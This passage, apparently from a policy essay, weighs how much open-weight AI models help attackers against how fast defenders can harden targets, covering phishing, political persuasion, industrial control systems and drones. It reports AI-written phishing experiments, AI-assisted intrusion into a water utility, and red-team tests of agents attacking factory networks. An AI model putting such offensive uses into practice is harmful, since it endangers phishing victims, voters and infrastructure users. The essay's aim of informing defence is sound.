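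Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, found that AI had caught up with human experts. Their tool, which used mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searched the web for each of 101 volunteers, compiled a profile and wrote an email to match. The profiles were accurate in 88% of cases. The tool's emails got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same as the experts' emails. The groups had only about 25 people each, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The volunteers had also signed up for "targeted marketing emails" and told the researchers where they worked or studied, so they were probably readier to click than a stranger would be.

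*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of personalised AI phishing so far, and the most relevant to open-weight models. The researchers targeted 7,741 employees of a German university. They assumed an attacker who wanted to avoid leaving traces with an AI company, so they used only models they could run themselves, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Given only an email address, the models searched for public information about each person and wrote the email.

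| Experiment | People | Generic emails | AI emails | Expert emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | About 4% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. This probably overstates its effect, because most people who got generic emails had no public profile online, and people without one clicked less. Among people with a profile, generic emails had click rates of 3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the email and on how much the models could find out about the recipient. Among these people, personalisation somewhat less than doubled the click rate.

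AI's main advantage was its low cost. A security researcher took 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 personalised emails, and 24 people clicked on them. In that time, the models could write about 930 emails on a single graphics card, at three cents each, and would get about 93 clicks at a 10% click rate. When tested on the attacks, the university's commercial spam filter flagged one email out of 3,949.

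Better models would probably get even more people to click. People with the most public information were the least likely to click, at 6.3%, compared with over 12% for everyone else. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles until the personal details disappeared, and a stronger model should do this less. Anyone can now download far stronger models than the ones in this experiment.

### What training achieves

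Many organisations train employees to recognise phishing by sending them fake phishing emails. Employees who click on one see a page explaining how to spot others. Ho and colleagues tested this approach on 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health over eight months in 2023. They randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked.

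Training lowered the click rate by 1.7 percentage points on average. If an attacker sends 20 people an email that normally fools one in ten, the chance that at least one clicks is 88%. If training cuts the individual rate from 10% to 8.3%, the chance is still 82%. More than half of the staff clicked at least once over eight months, and hundreds who had avoided seven fake emails fell for the eighth. The mandatory yearly security course made no measurable difference, since employees who had just finished it clicked as often as those who were overdue.

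The average effect was small partly because few people received any real training. Only those who clicked saw the training page, and more than half of the visits ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Those who completed several plain-text lessons failed more often. The trial is therefore strong evidence against training as organisations usually deliver it, but weaker evidence that people can't learn.

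Other large studies also found little benefit. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), by Lain and colleagues, followed about 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that this kind of training didn't help and could make employees more likely to fall for phishing. Ho and colleagues describe a smaller follow-up in which training helped a little, but no more than an email warning staff of consequences if they failed again. Most of the benefit may therefore come from being reminded that phishing exists.

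Some people are also consistently easier to fool. Hydari and colleagues analysed 17 campaigns covering 19,341 employees at an American university. Of those who clicked on one fake email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't. The researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking again by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They attribute most of the repeat clicking to lasting differences between employees, which fits the lower estimate better. Lessons that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails could largely remove the increase.

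*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports more encouraging results for training. Continuous exercises with immediate feedback cut employees' susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months. A fall over time is hard to interpret without an untrained comparison group, because changing the email alone can move the click rate from 2% to 31%. But the paper also found that employees in onboarding accounted for about a quarter of successful attacks while making up less than 10% of the workforce, so people probably do learn what normal email looks like at their workplace.

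They may also learn to recognise familiar scams. At the German university, two fake password warnings in 2024 fooled 5.3% and 7.0% of their recipients. A similar email in the later experiment fooled 4.1%. Czybik and colleagues suggest that staff had improved, but acknowledge that more of them may have been on holiday. Even if staff had improved, this would help less against AI, which can write a different email for each recipient as easily as a scammer could send everyone the same one.

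### Political persuasion

Changing someone's political opinion takes longer than phishing, which needs only a moment of inattention. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this so far. In them, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

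A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points compared with a control group, and a conversation with the same model moved it by about nine. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. Combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed.

The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts or claims that looked factual. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Personal details probably matter more in phishing because they make the sender believable, whereas political persuasion depends mainly on the reasons given.

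The most persuasive combinations were also less accurate, with 30% of their claims wrong. But telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than accurate ones. Removing the false claims would therefore probably leave much of the persuasive effect in place, which limits fact-checking as a defence.

A small open-weight model can be almost as useful to a propagandist as a large closed one. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent only that one. With this help, an open model with eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, was at least as persuasive as GPT-4o was in August 2024. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) had already shown in three experiments with 4,829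 people that openly available models could shift attitudes on policies such as a carbon tax.

Opinions about candidates in a real election seem harder to change. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the American experiment, about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The larger shift was about four times the effect of traditional adverts tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, according to The Doctor Will See You Now.

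Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments are the better guide on conversation because they were much larger and more likely to detect a difference of a few points. Tailoring added little in both cases.

Experiments like these may be a poor guide to ordinary life. Researchers paid the British participants, and the voters in the election experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Outside an experiment, a propagandist first has to get people to talk to the chatbot. If 1% of voters did so and each moved by four points, average opinion would move by 0.04 points. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on American election campaigns,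 and their best estimate of the average persuasive effect of contacting voters was zero. Opposing campaigns can also use the same models, which may cancel out some of the effect.

For now, the difficulty of finding an audience probably limits the offensive value of persuasive open models more than the audience's resistance does. Platforms can make finding an audience harder by removing fake accounts, but they can't see conversations in apps they don't run.

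### Warnings and how long they last

If training people to recognise phishing does little, a warning just before the attempt might do more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested such a warning in an experiment with 2,144 Americans who each held a mistaken belief about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own political party. ChatGPT then tried to talk participants out of their mistaken belief in three rounds of conversation.

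The strongest warning reduced the change in belief by 28% (plausible range 16% to 40%). People who had read it wrote more and argued back more. A vaguer notice, saying that AI models can be biased and that developers try to correct this, reduced the change significantly less. A short text can therefore make people harder to persuade within minutes, but nearly three-quarters of the effect remained even with the strongest warning.

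The experiment also showed that a warning can do harm. ChatGPT had been told to be truthful and was arguing for the view that most economists hold, so the warning made people less likely to give up a mistaken belief. Among those who had firmly held that belief, 34% abandoned it without a warning and 22% did so with the strongest one. Those who had read the strongest warning also trusted AI chatbots less in general and were less willing to use one again to challenge their opinions.

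Another approach is to teach people how manipulation works before they encounter it. The psychologist William McGuire called this inoculation in the early 1960s, because it exposes people to a weakened form of a misleading argument. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues reported that short YouTube videos about manipulation techniques improved viewers' recognition of those techniques by about 5% on average. The researchers tested viewers within a day of the video, so the result does not show whether the improvement lasted beyond that.

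Rakoen Maertens and colleagues studied how long such protection lasts. In their 2021 experiments, people who had played a game in which they produced fake news rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards. The effect lasted at least three months when the researchers tested people regularly, but was no longer significant after two months when they did not. Security training fades at a similar rate. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people's scores on security quizzes had returned to pre-training levels within four or five months, and one in which the benefit disappeared within a month. Staff who are trained once a year may therefore be unprotected for most of the year.

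In the decay model, forgetting makes r large. Repeating the lesson helps, but people have limited patience for it. Ho and colleagues cite research linking frequent warnings to fatigue and stress.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from better judgement. When Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed several studies of inoculation games in 2023, they found that players had mainly become more inclined to call headlines false, including true ones. Suppose a reader sees 95 true stories and five false ones, and would normally believe them all. If a warning makes her reject a fifth of each kind, she rejects one false story and 19 true ones. If most of what people read is true, general suspicion can easily do more harm than the false stories it stops would have done.

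### Whose decision it has to be

The evidence doesn't support the strong claim that human psychology is fixed. A short warning weakened persuasion, better-designed lessons reduced repeat clicking, and staff may have grown wary of familiar emails. But no intervention in these studies came close to removing the tendencies that make people vulnerable. People change what they are suspicious of much more readily than how they decide whom to trust, and Heiding and colleagues note that phishing still exploits weaknesses researchers described nearly twenty years ago.

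The claim that individuals learn slowly has much better support, particularly for a general skill such as spotting an unfamiliar fake. Most of the evidence comes from brief, dull lessons that people closed as soon as they could. A more demanding course might work better, although Ho and colleagues cite a study in which people who had failed repeatedly took an intensive course and still failed more often than their coworkers.

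Institutions can often limit the harm from an individual's mistake. Call-back rules do this for payments, and cryptographic logins do it for passwords. According to HR Dive, the San Diego researchers recommend similar protections for offices, including two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website. An employee may still believe a fake email, but her password manager will not fill in her password on the fake page.

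A company can also use a language model to screen emails before they reach staff. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97.25% of 381 emails as phishing or genuine, with no false alarms. The filter that caught one email in 3,949 did far worse, though the two tests used different emails. Like other detectors, the model would need regular updates as attackers adapt.

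Colleagues can also protect one another. *Phishing in Organizations* found that employees' reports of suspicious emails could protect a whole company without creating much work. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, employees reported only 5.6% of the fake emails they received, but few reports are enough. If 50 people get the same email and each has a 5.6% chance of reporting it, there is a 94% chance that somebody will, and the company can then delete the other copies. Personalised emails make this harder because no two are identical. The company has to find something they share, such as the sender's name, which would have exposed the emails in the German experiment.

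These measures protect people at work much better than people at home. Someone who gets a fraudulent message on her own phone has no IT department, and her bank or email provider can help only if the attack passes through its systems. A model that writes convincing messages will therefore lose little of its value for attacking people like her.

Political beliefs are harder still to protect, because nobody else can properly decide what a voter believes. A democratic government can't put an opinion on hold while it checks how the voter formed it, the way a bank can with a payment. It can require campaigns to disclose that a chatbot works for them, and platforms can remove networks of fake accounts, but voters still have to judge the arguments themselves.

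## Physical infrastructure

The obstacles to changing physical infrastructure are practical. Pumps, transformers and railway signals are expensive and run almost continuously, and their owners expect them to last for decades. Few people would object on principle to changing the controller on a water pump, though many would object to a government trying to correct voters' opinions.

An attacker can target the software that controls a plant or the plant itself. Programmers can in principle fix the software, though the fix usually arrives late. A software update cannot strengthen a transformer's steel, so the owner can only shield the transformer, duplicate it or repair it after an attack.

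### Why owners patch control software late

Operational technology (OT) means the computers that run machinery, as opposed to office information technology. Many are programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that read sensors and control valves, pumps and switches. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) gives a typical life of three to five years for office equipment and 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, for OT. A controller bought in 2026 could still be running in 2040.

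Many industrial processes run continuously, so the owner has to plan a shutdown days or weeks ahead to install an update. Both the supplier and the owner should test the update thoroughly before installing it, because a bad update at a chemical works, for example, could injure somebody. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. Some controllers have too little memory to add modern protections such as encryption, and others run operating systems that the developers no longer support. Often only one company can service the equipment, and it may stop doing so if the owner installs another company's security software without its approval.

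Transport systems can also be slow to replace. In 1998, San Francisco's light rail began using a train control system that loaded its software from floppy disks. The city did not sign a contract to replace it until 2024.

An owner cannot schedule an update until the supplier has written one. Suppliers took 150 days on average to fix flaws from 2015 and 2016 in the screens that operators use to run a plant, according to a study reported by SecurityWeek. It can take much longer. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, exploited a controller flaw that experts explained publicly in 2010, but ENISA's *Window of exposure… a real problem for SCADA systems?* (2013) dates the manufacturer's response to 2012.

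Owners then add their own delay. *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, Li et al., 2017) tracked more than 100,000 internet-connected industrial devices and found that fewer than 30% had been patched within 60 days of a flaw's announcement. In the decay model, k is therefore below about 0.18 a month, lower than the estimate for ordinary company software. The long-run rate is probably lower still, because the most careful owners patch first.

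These figures are old, but newer ones don't suggest the problem has gone away. In 2025 a quarter of the security advisories for industrial equipment offered neither a patch nor any other way to reduce the risk, according to Dragos' *Launched* (2026). Dragos sells security for such equipment, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but it judged that only 3% of the flaws needed immediate action. Another 71% could wait for the next maintenance period or for some other protection, and the rest weren't worth fixing. So an owner who leaves a controller unpatched for months may be making a reasonable choice.

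Updates may not always need a shutdown. *ICSPatch* (2022) describes a research prototype that repairs a controller's program while it is running. A controller repeats a short cycle of reading sensors and sending commands, and the prototype inserts the repair during the brief idle time in each cycle. Its developers tried it on a controller connected to a simulated desalination plant, and in most of their tests it located the flaw in under a minute. An owner would still have to check that the repair was safe. AI may speed up this work too, but CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (July 2026) found that the best results in AI-assisted repair still came from controlled or pilot settings.

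### Replacing a transformer

Large power transformers raise the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances, and lower it near the customer. They often last 40 years. According to ARPA-E (2026), the US Energy Department's research agency, manufacturers build an average of only about 1.3 transformers of each design. A neighbouring utility's spare will therefore rarely fit. The largest transformers weigh around 400 tons.

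In 2020 an American utility could expect a new transformer within months. By 2024 the wait was two to four years, and one US factory quoted five, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by NIAC, a council that advises the president. POWER magazine puts the average wait in mid-2025 at 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid. More factories could shorten these delays, which come from high demand and scarce materials, but even the 2020 wait was far longer than a town can comfortably go without electricity.

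An attack on software can also damage equipment. If someone exploits a flaw in a controller to ruin a pump, patching the controller afterwards will protect the next pump but won't repair the first. A delay in patching can therefore do much more harm to a utility than to an office.

### What owners do instead of patching

Owners who can't patch their systems can isolate them, which counts as a patch at a checkpoint. They can also use manual operation and spare parts, which are remedies, or redundancy, which can be either a checkpoint patch or a remedy.

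| Measure | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Keeps out attackers who need a remote connection | Staff and suppliers want remote access |
| Separate safety system | Brings the plant to a safe state when its main controls fail | May interrupt the service, and is less independent if it shares a network |
| Manual operation | Keeps the service going without the computers | Needs trained people on site |
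| Redundancy | Lets a second machine take over | Identical machines have the same flaws |
| Spare parts | Shortens the outage | Expensive, and often fit only one site |

Isolation is the cheapest of these, but owners have been slow to adopt it. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over an internet-connected controller that still had its factory password at a water pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. At least 75 controllers of the same make were compromised across the country, according to official records cited in Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*. The US authorities told owners to disconnect such devices from the open internet and change the passwords. In July 2026, attackers targeted more than 100 water systems that were still exposed, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026), and CISA repeated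 this advice.

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small and without an IT department. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that more than 70% of those it had recently inspected were violating basic federal security requirements. Sabin (2026) recounts in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that the agency had also tried to make utilities adopt simple protections, but withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. The protections were good and inexpensive, but nobody could get the owners of all these systems to apply them.

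Old plants can also lose their isolation. Some American waterworks date from the 1940s and 1950s, and their controls were never meant to go online, according to Contractor's *Wave of Cyberattacks Targets Nation's Water Infrastructure*. Later owners connected them so that staff could monitor them remotely. A plant with no direct internet connection may still be reachable through the company's office network. Dragos found poor separation between plant and office networks in 81% of its assessments, though companies that hire an assessor may not be typical.

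Manual operation can work well for a short time. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours, largely by going to substations and working the switches by hand. The American water attacks of 2026 also forced some utilities to run their equipment manually. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) reports losses of pressure, flooding and boil-water notices. In Minnesota a coordinated attack reached more than 30 municipal systems but took only one treatment plant offline, for a few hours. Manual operation is harder to keep up for months, especially at a plant where automation has replaced the staff who used to do it.

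Redundancy protects better against accidents than against attacks. Engineers usually plan a power grid so that it can lose any one major component without a blackout. But an attacker can disable two components at once, particularly if both run the same software. In a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen, a single gateway had open connections to 14 industrial devices, so an intruder who controlled the gateway could reach all of them.

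Spares help most where replacement is slowest. If a utility has a compatible spare transformer and can install it in eight weeks instead of waiting 128 weeks for a replacement, the spare shortens the loss by 94%. Spares don't prevent attacks, and the cost of buying and moving spares keeps some utilities from stocking them, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

### What the public record shows about AI

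On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States. WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026), a notice from the water industry's security network, describes the activity as reconnaissance and capability development. Sabin adds that such devices had played a key role in the attacks on water systems. But the warning doesn't establish that AI caused any particular outage.

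No one has publicly attributed the disruptive incidents of 2026 to AI, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). These include the attacks on American water utilities and one that stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Officials suspect that hackers backed by Iran carried them out, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026), but the FBI and EPA have not named a country.

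An attacker who finds an exposed controller that still has its factory password hardly needs AI. AI may help more with equipment the attacker doesn't understand. Security experts told Sabin that hackers used to buy industrial devices or study their manuals before attacking them, and that AI reduces this work. The obscurity of their equipment has long given plant owners some protection without fixing its vulnerabilities, and they can't restore that protection once a public model can explain the equipment.

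In the best-documented case, an unknown intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models in January 2026 to explore the office network of a water utility serving the Monterrey area in Mexico. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* (2026) reports that Claude identified a server connected to the utility's industrial systems as an important target, although the intruder had shown no particular interest in or knowledge of such systems. The AI saved time and supplied knowledge that the intruder apparently lacked, but an ordinary login barrier blocked attempts to access the server. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the controls, and saw no new kind of industrial attack.

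Laboratory results are more worrying. Booz Allen built an isolated copy of a factory's network and gave AI models eight objectives. The models achieved all of them, and one got from the outer defences to the control area in just over 16 minutes. The models needed a person's approval before taking any physical action. Firewalls and monitoring slowed them or raised alarms, but often didn't stop them.

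The security company Frenos tested whether 10 models could plan attacks on industrial systems. Three succeeded in about 90% of attempts, while the best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% and the best American open-weight model in 5.2% (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*). The foreign model did better than three of the models that Frenos considered frontier models, so open weights alone do not explain the gap. Frenos did not name any of the models, so readers cannot tell how recent the open ones were.

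Planning an attack is also far from carrying one out. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* notes that the models received information about their targets, sometimes left out necessary steps, and assumed access they didn't have. Frenos did not show that the models could choose a target or carry out an attack without human direction.

Open models could match the best scores in the Frenos test by about mid-2027 if they trail closed ones here by the six or seven months that Epoch AI measured for cyber skills in general. Few utilities will have replaced their controllers by then, but utilities could take the controllers off the internet, change the passwords and separate them from the office network. The Mexican case suggests that such basic barriers are still worth having.

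### Drones and large sites

In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe wrote that there was no cheap, effective defence against drone attacks on airports and oil facilities. Drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport for more than a day in December 2018, and in September 2019 drones and missiles hit a Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq, briefly halving the country's output. A large site has many vulnerable points, so guards can't simply block a drone's way.

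The number of sites matters as much as their size. If protecting one site costs $5 million, a major airport can probably afford it. Protecting 10,000 substations at that price would cost $50 billion, and an attacker could look for one that defenders had missed.

The war in Ukraine has since produced cheaper defences. Radio jamming used to stop many small drones, but by 2025 both armies were flying drones that didn't need a radio link, some of which used image recognition to navigate at the end of a flight. Against larger, long-range drones, Ukraine developed interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each, while the drones they destroy cost tens of thousands and an air-defence missile can cost more than a million. Shevlane and Dafoe's statement is therefore no longer quite true for long-range drones, although the interceptors still need radar and trained crews to guide them.

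Ukraine has also put concrete shelters and walls of stone-filled cages around electrical transformers. These can stop fragments and some drones, but not a direct hit by a heavy missile.

Russia responded partly by sending more drones. Ukraine's air force said that Russia launched 810 drones and decoys on the night of 7 September 2025, and that defenders stopped 747 of them, or 92%. More than 50 still hit. At the same interception rate, about eight drones out of 100 would have got through. In January 2026, after another large attack with drones and missiles, Kyiv's mayor said about half of the city's apartment buildings had no heating.

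Russia has not been able to protect all its large sites either. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged bombers at several air bases far from the front, even though a military airfield has much better defences than a typical power station.

Countries at peace have made less progress in defending against drones. Copenhagen Airport closed for almost four hours in September 2025 because of reported drones, nearly seven years after drone reports closed Gatwick. Shooting at a drone over a city or a runway can endanger people below, and jamming may interfere with aircraft. In the United States, the owner of a substation generally has no legal right to do either.

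Large language models probably matter less than hardware and small image-recognition programs, both in attacking substations with drones and in defending them. Whether a developer publishes or withholds a language model's weights would therefore probably make little difference to the danger.

Ukraine's experience shows that people can protect physical targets much faster than they do in peacetime. Under constant attack, engineers could see within days whether a defence worked, and the government had strong reasons to fund defences and set aside ordinary rules. In the decay model, war raised k, but it also raised r because the attackers adapted just as urgently. Protection against drones was therefore less durable than most improvements to physical plant and needed constant renewal, like a bank's fraud filter.

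Ukraine also made most of its fast changes around the plant, not to the plant itself. It could build a wall or an interceptor within weeks or months, but it couldn't make large transformers that quickly and had to rely partly on equipment donated from abroad. A country at peace could start building shelters and stocking spares before an attack, but its utilities would have to pay for protection they might never need.

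## Where the distinction breaks down

Calling a target "unpatchable" can be misleading, because defenders can sometimes protect it without changing it much. Ukraine protected its electrical transformers by building walls around them, and a bank can protect a mother from a cloned-voice scam by holding her transfer. Capabilities against patchable targets may also not lose value as expected, because a released model may improve over time, defenders may have a better one, and AI may speed up patching.

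### Attacks with several stages

Most attacks need several steps and fail if any one step fails. Even when the final target is a trusting person or a human body, at least one step usually depends on something people can change, such as a payment system or a DNA supplier's software. One objection to the distinction is that defenders need only one patchable step, so it hardly matters whether they can patch the final target.

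Suppose a gang phones people using cloned voices. The victim answers half the time and believes the voice half the time. Her bank lets the payment through 90% of the time, and the gang moves the money on before anyone can freeze it 80% of the time. If the stages are independent, the chance of success is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.18

so 18 calls in 100 succeed. If the bank starts delaying payments to new recipients, and the delay cuts its stage from 0.9 to 0.1, only two calls in 100 succeed. Success falls ninefold, even though people believe the voice as often as before. It would fall ninefold whatever the other three numbers were.

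Suppose the gang can also send a courier to collect cash, which works half the time. The payment stage fails only if both routes fail. Before the delay, that happens 5% of the time (0.1 × 0.5), so the stage succeeds 95% of the time. After the delay, both routes fail 45% of the time, so the stage succeeds 55% of the time. Successful calls fall from 19 in 100 to 11, a cut of 42% instead of the 89% without the courier. Even if the bank stopped every transfer to the gang, successful calls would fall only to ten in 100, because the courier would still collect the cash from those.

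A checkpoint can protect an unpatchable target only if attackers can't easily avoid it. Attackers can get around DNA screening by ordering from suppliers that don't screen, and criminals who could no longer copy payment cards turned to online shopping.

A good checkpoint also limits repeated attempts. An attacker with a 10% chance of success per try has an 88% chance of getting through in 20 tries, but only 27% if the system locks after three. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) separates targets that react to earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks an account, from those an attacker can reset, such as a program on the attacker's own computer. Repeated tries help AI agents much more against targets that can be reset. A browser maker can't see someone practising on a downloaded copy, whereas a bank sees every attempted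 payment.

Assuming that stages are independent can also make a defence look better than it is. One simulated attack in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) has ten steps, which include recovering a login credential and then reusing it, so success at one step makes another easier. Differences in attackers' skill can also link success at one stage to success at the next. Suppose half of attackers are experts who pass each of two stages 90% of the time, and the rest are novices who pass each 10% of the time. The average pass rate at each stage is 50%, so independence predicts that 25% of attacks will pass both. The actual figure is 41%, because the experts who pass the first stage usually pass the second. An extra check that stopped every novice would reduce this only to 40.5%.

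Cheap attacks also make a checkpoint less effective. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that AI agents can attack thousands of targets and still profit if very few attempts succeed. If voice cloning let the gang make nine times as many calls, it would have as many victims as before even if each call were one-ninth as likely to succeed.

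The objection therefore holds for many frauds and some biological attacks, where a single checkpoint covers most of the practical routes, but not for attacks that have no such checkpoint, such as a chatbot that persuades a voter in an app no platform controls.

### Old models with new tools

In the decay equation, a released model's uplift is constant. But a model's capabilities also depend on the software around it, any further training, and how much computing its user can afford, all of which can improve after release. A model's offensive value may therefore rise even while defenders are hardening its targets.

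In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed ways of improving finished models, such as teaching them to use a web browser. For each one, they estimated how much more computing the original training would have needed to produce the same gain. Most matched more than a fivefold increase in training computing and some more than a twentyfold increase, although the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original. The review covered general abilities, not attacks.

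Wei and colleagues tested how much they could improve a fairly small open-weight model's hacking with eight hours of computing on one high-end processor and no help from a stronger model. They tried giving it more attempts, letting it work for longer, and training it on its own successful solutions, among other changes. They could raise its success rate on one set of problems by more than 40%, so a model that had solved 50 problems would solve over 70. The result shows how little computing it can take to improve a model, but it doesn't show that this model was dangerous, because the problems came from a competition for high school students.

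More computing can produce large gains without any training. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of cyber task a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long the task would take a human. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when AISI let it process 20 times as much text per task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an earlier test in which models solved about 8% of the tasks only after a fivefold increase in the budget, and the average attempt still cost only about $10.

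AISI also found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. If that holds for open-weight models, an attacker with a fixed amount of money gets a similar improvement every time the price of computing halves, without changing the model.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which describes an attempt to make OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss as good at hacking as possible. No method added more than four percentage points. The paper suggests this was because the model had already been trained extensively to carry out long tasks, and most of its remaining failures had little to do with hacking. Repeated attempts would eventually have helped, but the model would have needed hundreds per problem to reach 50% on the professional-level set.

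How much a model improves after release therefore seems to depend on how much its developer left undone. AISI found that older models gain less from bigger budgets than newer ones do, so most old models will probably improve for a while and then level off. A sudden jump is still possible, and Toner accepts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that somebody may invent a technique that makes already released models much better at hacking.

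Improvement also seems more likely in some fields than in others. AISI saw the biggest gains where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, but the models soon stopped improving on a set of healthcare questions. An attacker learns within seconds whether an exploit works, whereas a novice in a laboratory may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed.

None of this affects decay, which counts only the value lost as defenders harden targets. But people care about the total. For example, new tools could double a model's uplift in its first year and then add nothing more.

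| Case | Offensive value after five years, uplift constant | Offensive value after five years, uplift doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 9% of release-day value | 18% |
| Slow | 56% | 112% |
| No fix | 100% | 200% |

In the quick case, the doubling makes little difference compared with patching. In the slow case, the model is more dangerous after five years of repairs than it was on release day. So the objection is correct, but it makes the difference between fast and slow targets more important. It also means the quick case is somewhat too optimistic for software, because an improved model may find flaws defenders didn't know about.

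### Newer models in defenders' hands

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so defenders with one of those closed models should be able to find whatever an open model can find, and fix it first. Some people conclude that a weaker model poses no great danger once public, whatever it attacks, because a stronger one can always defend against it.

Toner has heard people argue that defenders could use GPT-6 against hackers who use GPT-5, or use Claude 5 to help develop vaccines against viruses engineered with Claude 4. She thinks this can work "to some extent in some cases", and describes it as one way to use the adaptation buffer. But a terrorist needs only a fixed level of AI capability, and the cost of matching that level falls quickly once one developer has reached it. The better model helps only if defenders have turned it into working protection before that level becomes cheap to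 match.

Project Glasswing provides the best test so far, because 13 large American organisations had Mythos Preview for months while attackers had nothing as good. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares them with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese companies, and took no longer to fix flaws that people reported to them. Open-source volunteers, by contrast, have a backlog of flaws to fix.

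The effect on attacks is less clear. The share of these organisations' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%. But the number exploited within three months of disclosure stayed at about 6.5 a month, with no change relative to other large non-Chinese companies. The share fell because the organisations disclosed many extra flaws that nobody attacked.

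Mosk therefore doesn't claim that defenders have beaten attackers to flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. Any such effect should come later, since by the time the programme started, attackers had probably developed most of the exploits they used in those months. The counts are also too small to reveal a moderate rise or fall in attacks. Still, there is no sign so far that the extra disclosures gave attackers a list of new targets, as they could have.

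Companies without the model may have benefited too, because outside researchers who earn money by finding flaws started to avoid code that Mythos Preview was already searching. Mosk estimates that a researcher who had worked only on the Glasswing organisations' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in most other companies' code. Part of the 57% drop may continue an earlier trend.

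Patrick Garrity, who is critical of Glasswing's record on fixes, agrees that current models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Attackers and defenders seem more evenly matched when they have similar models. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set AI agents to attack and defend at the same time, and found no significant difference in success once defenders also had to keep their services running. A better model might well give one side an advantage, though Commey notes that generating possible attacks often takes fewer resources than checking every patch.

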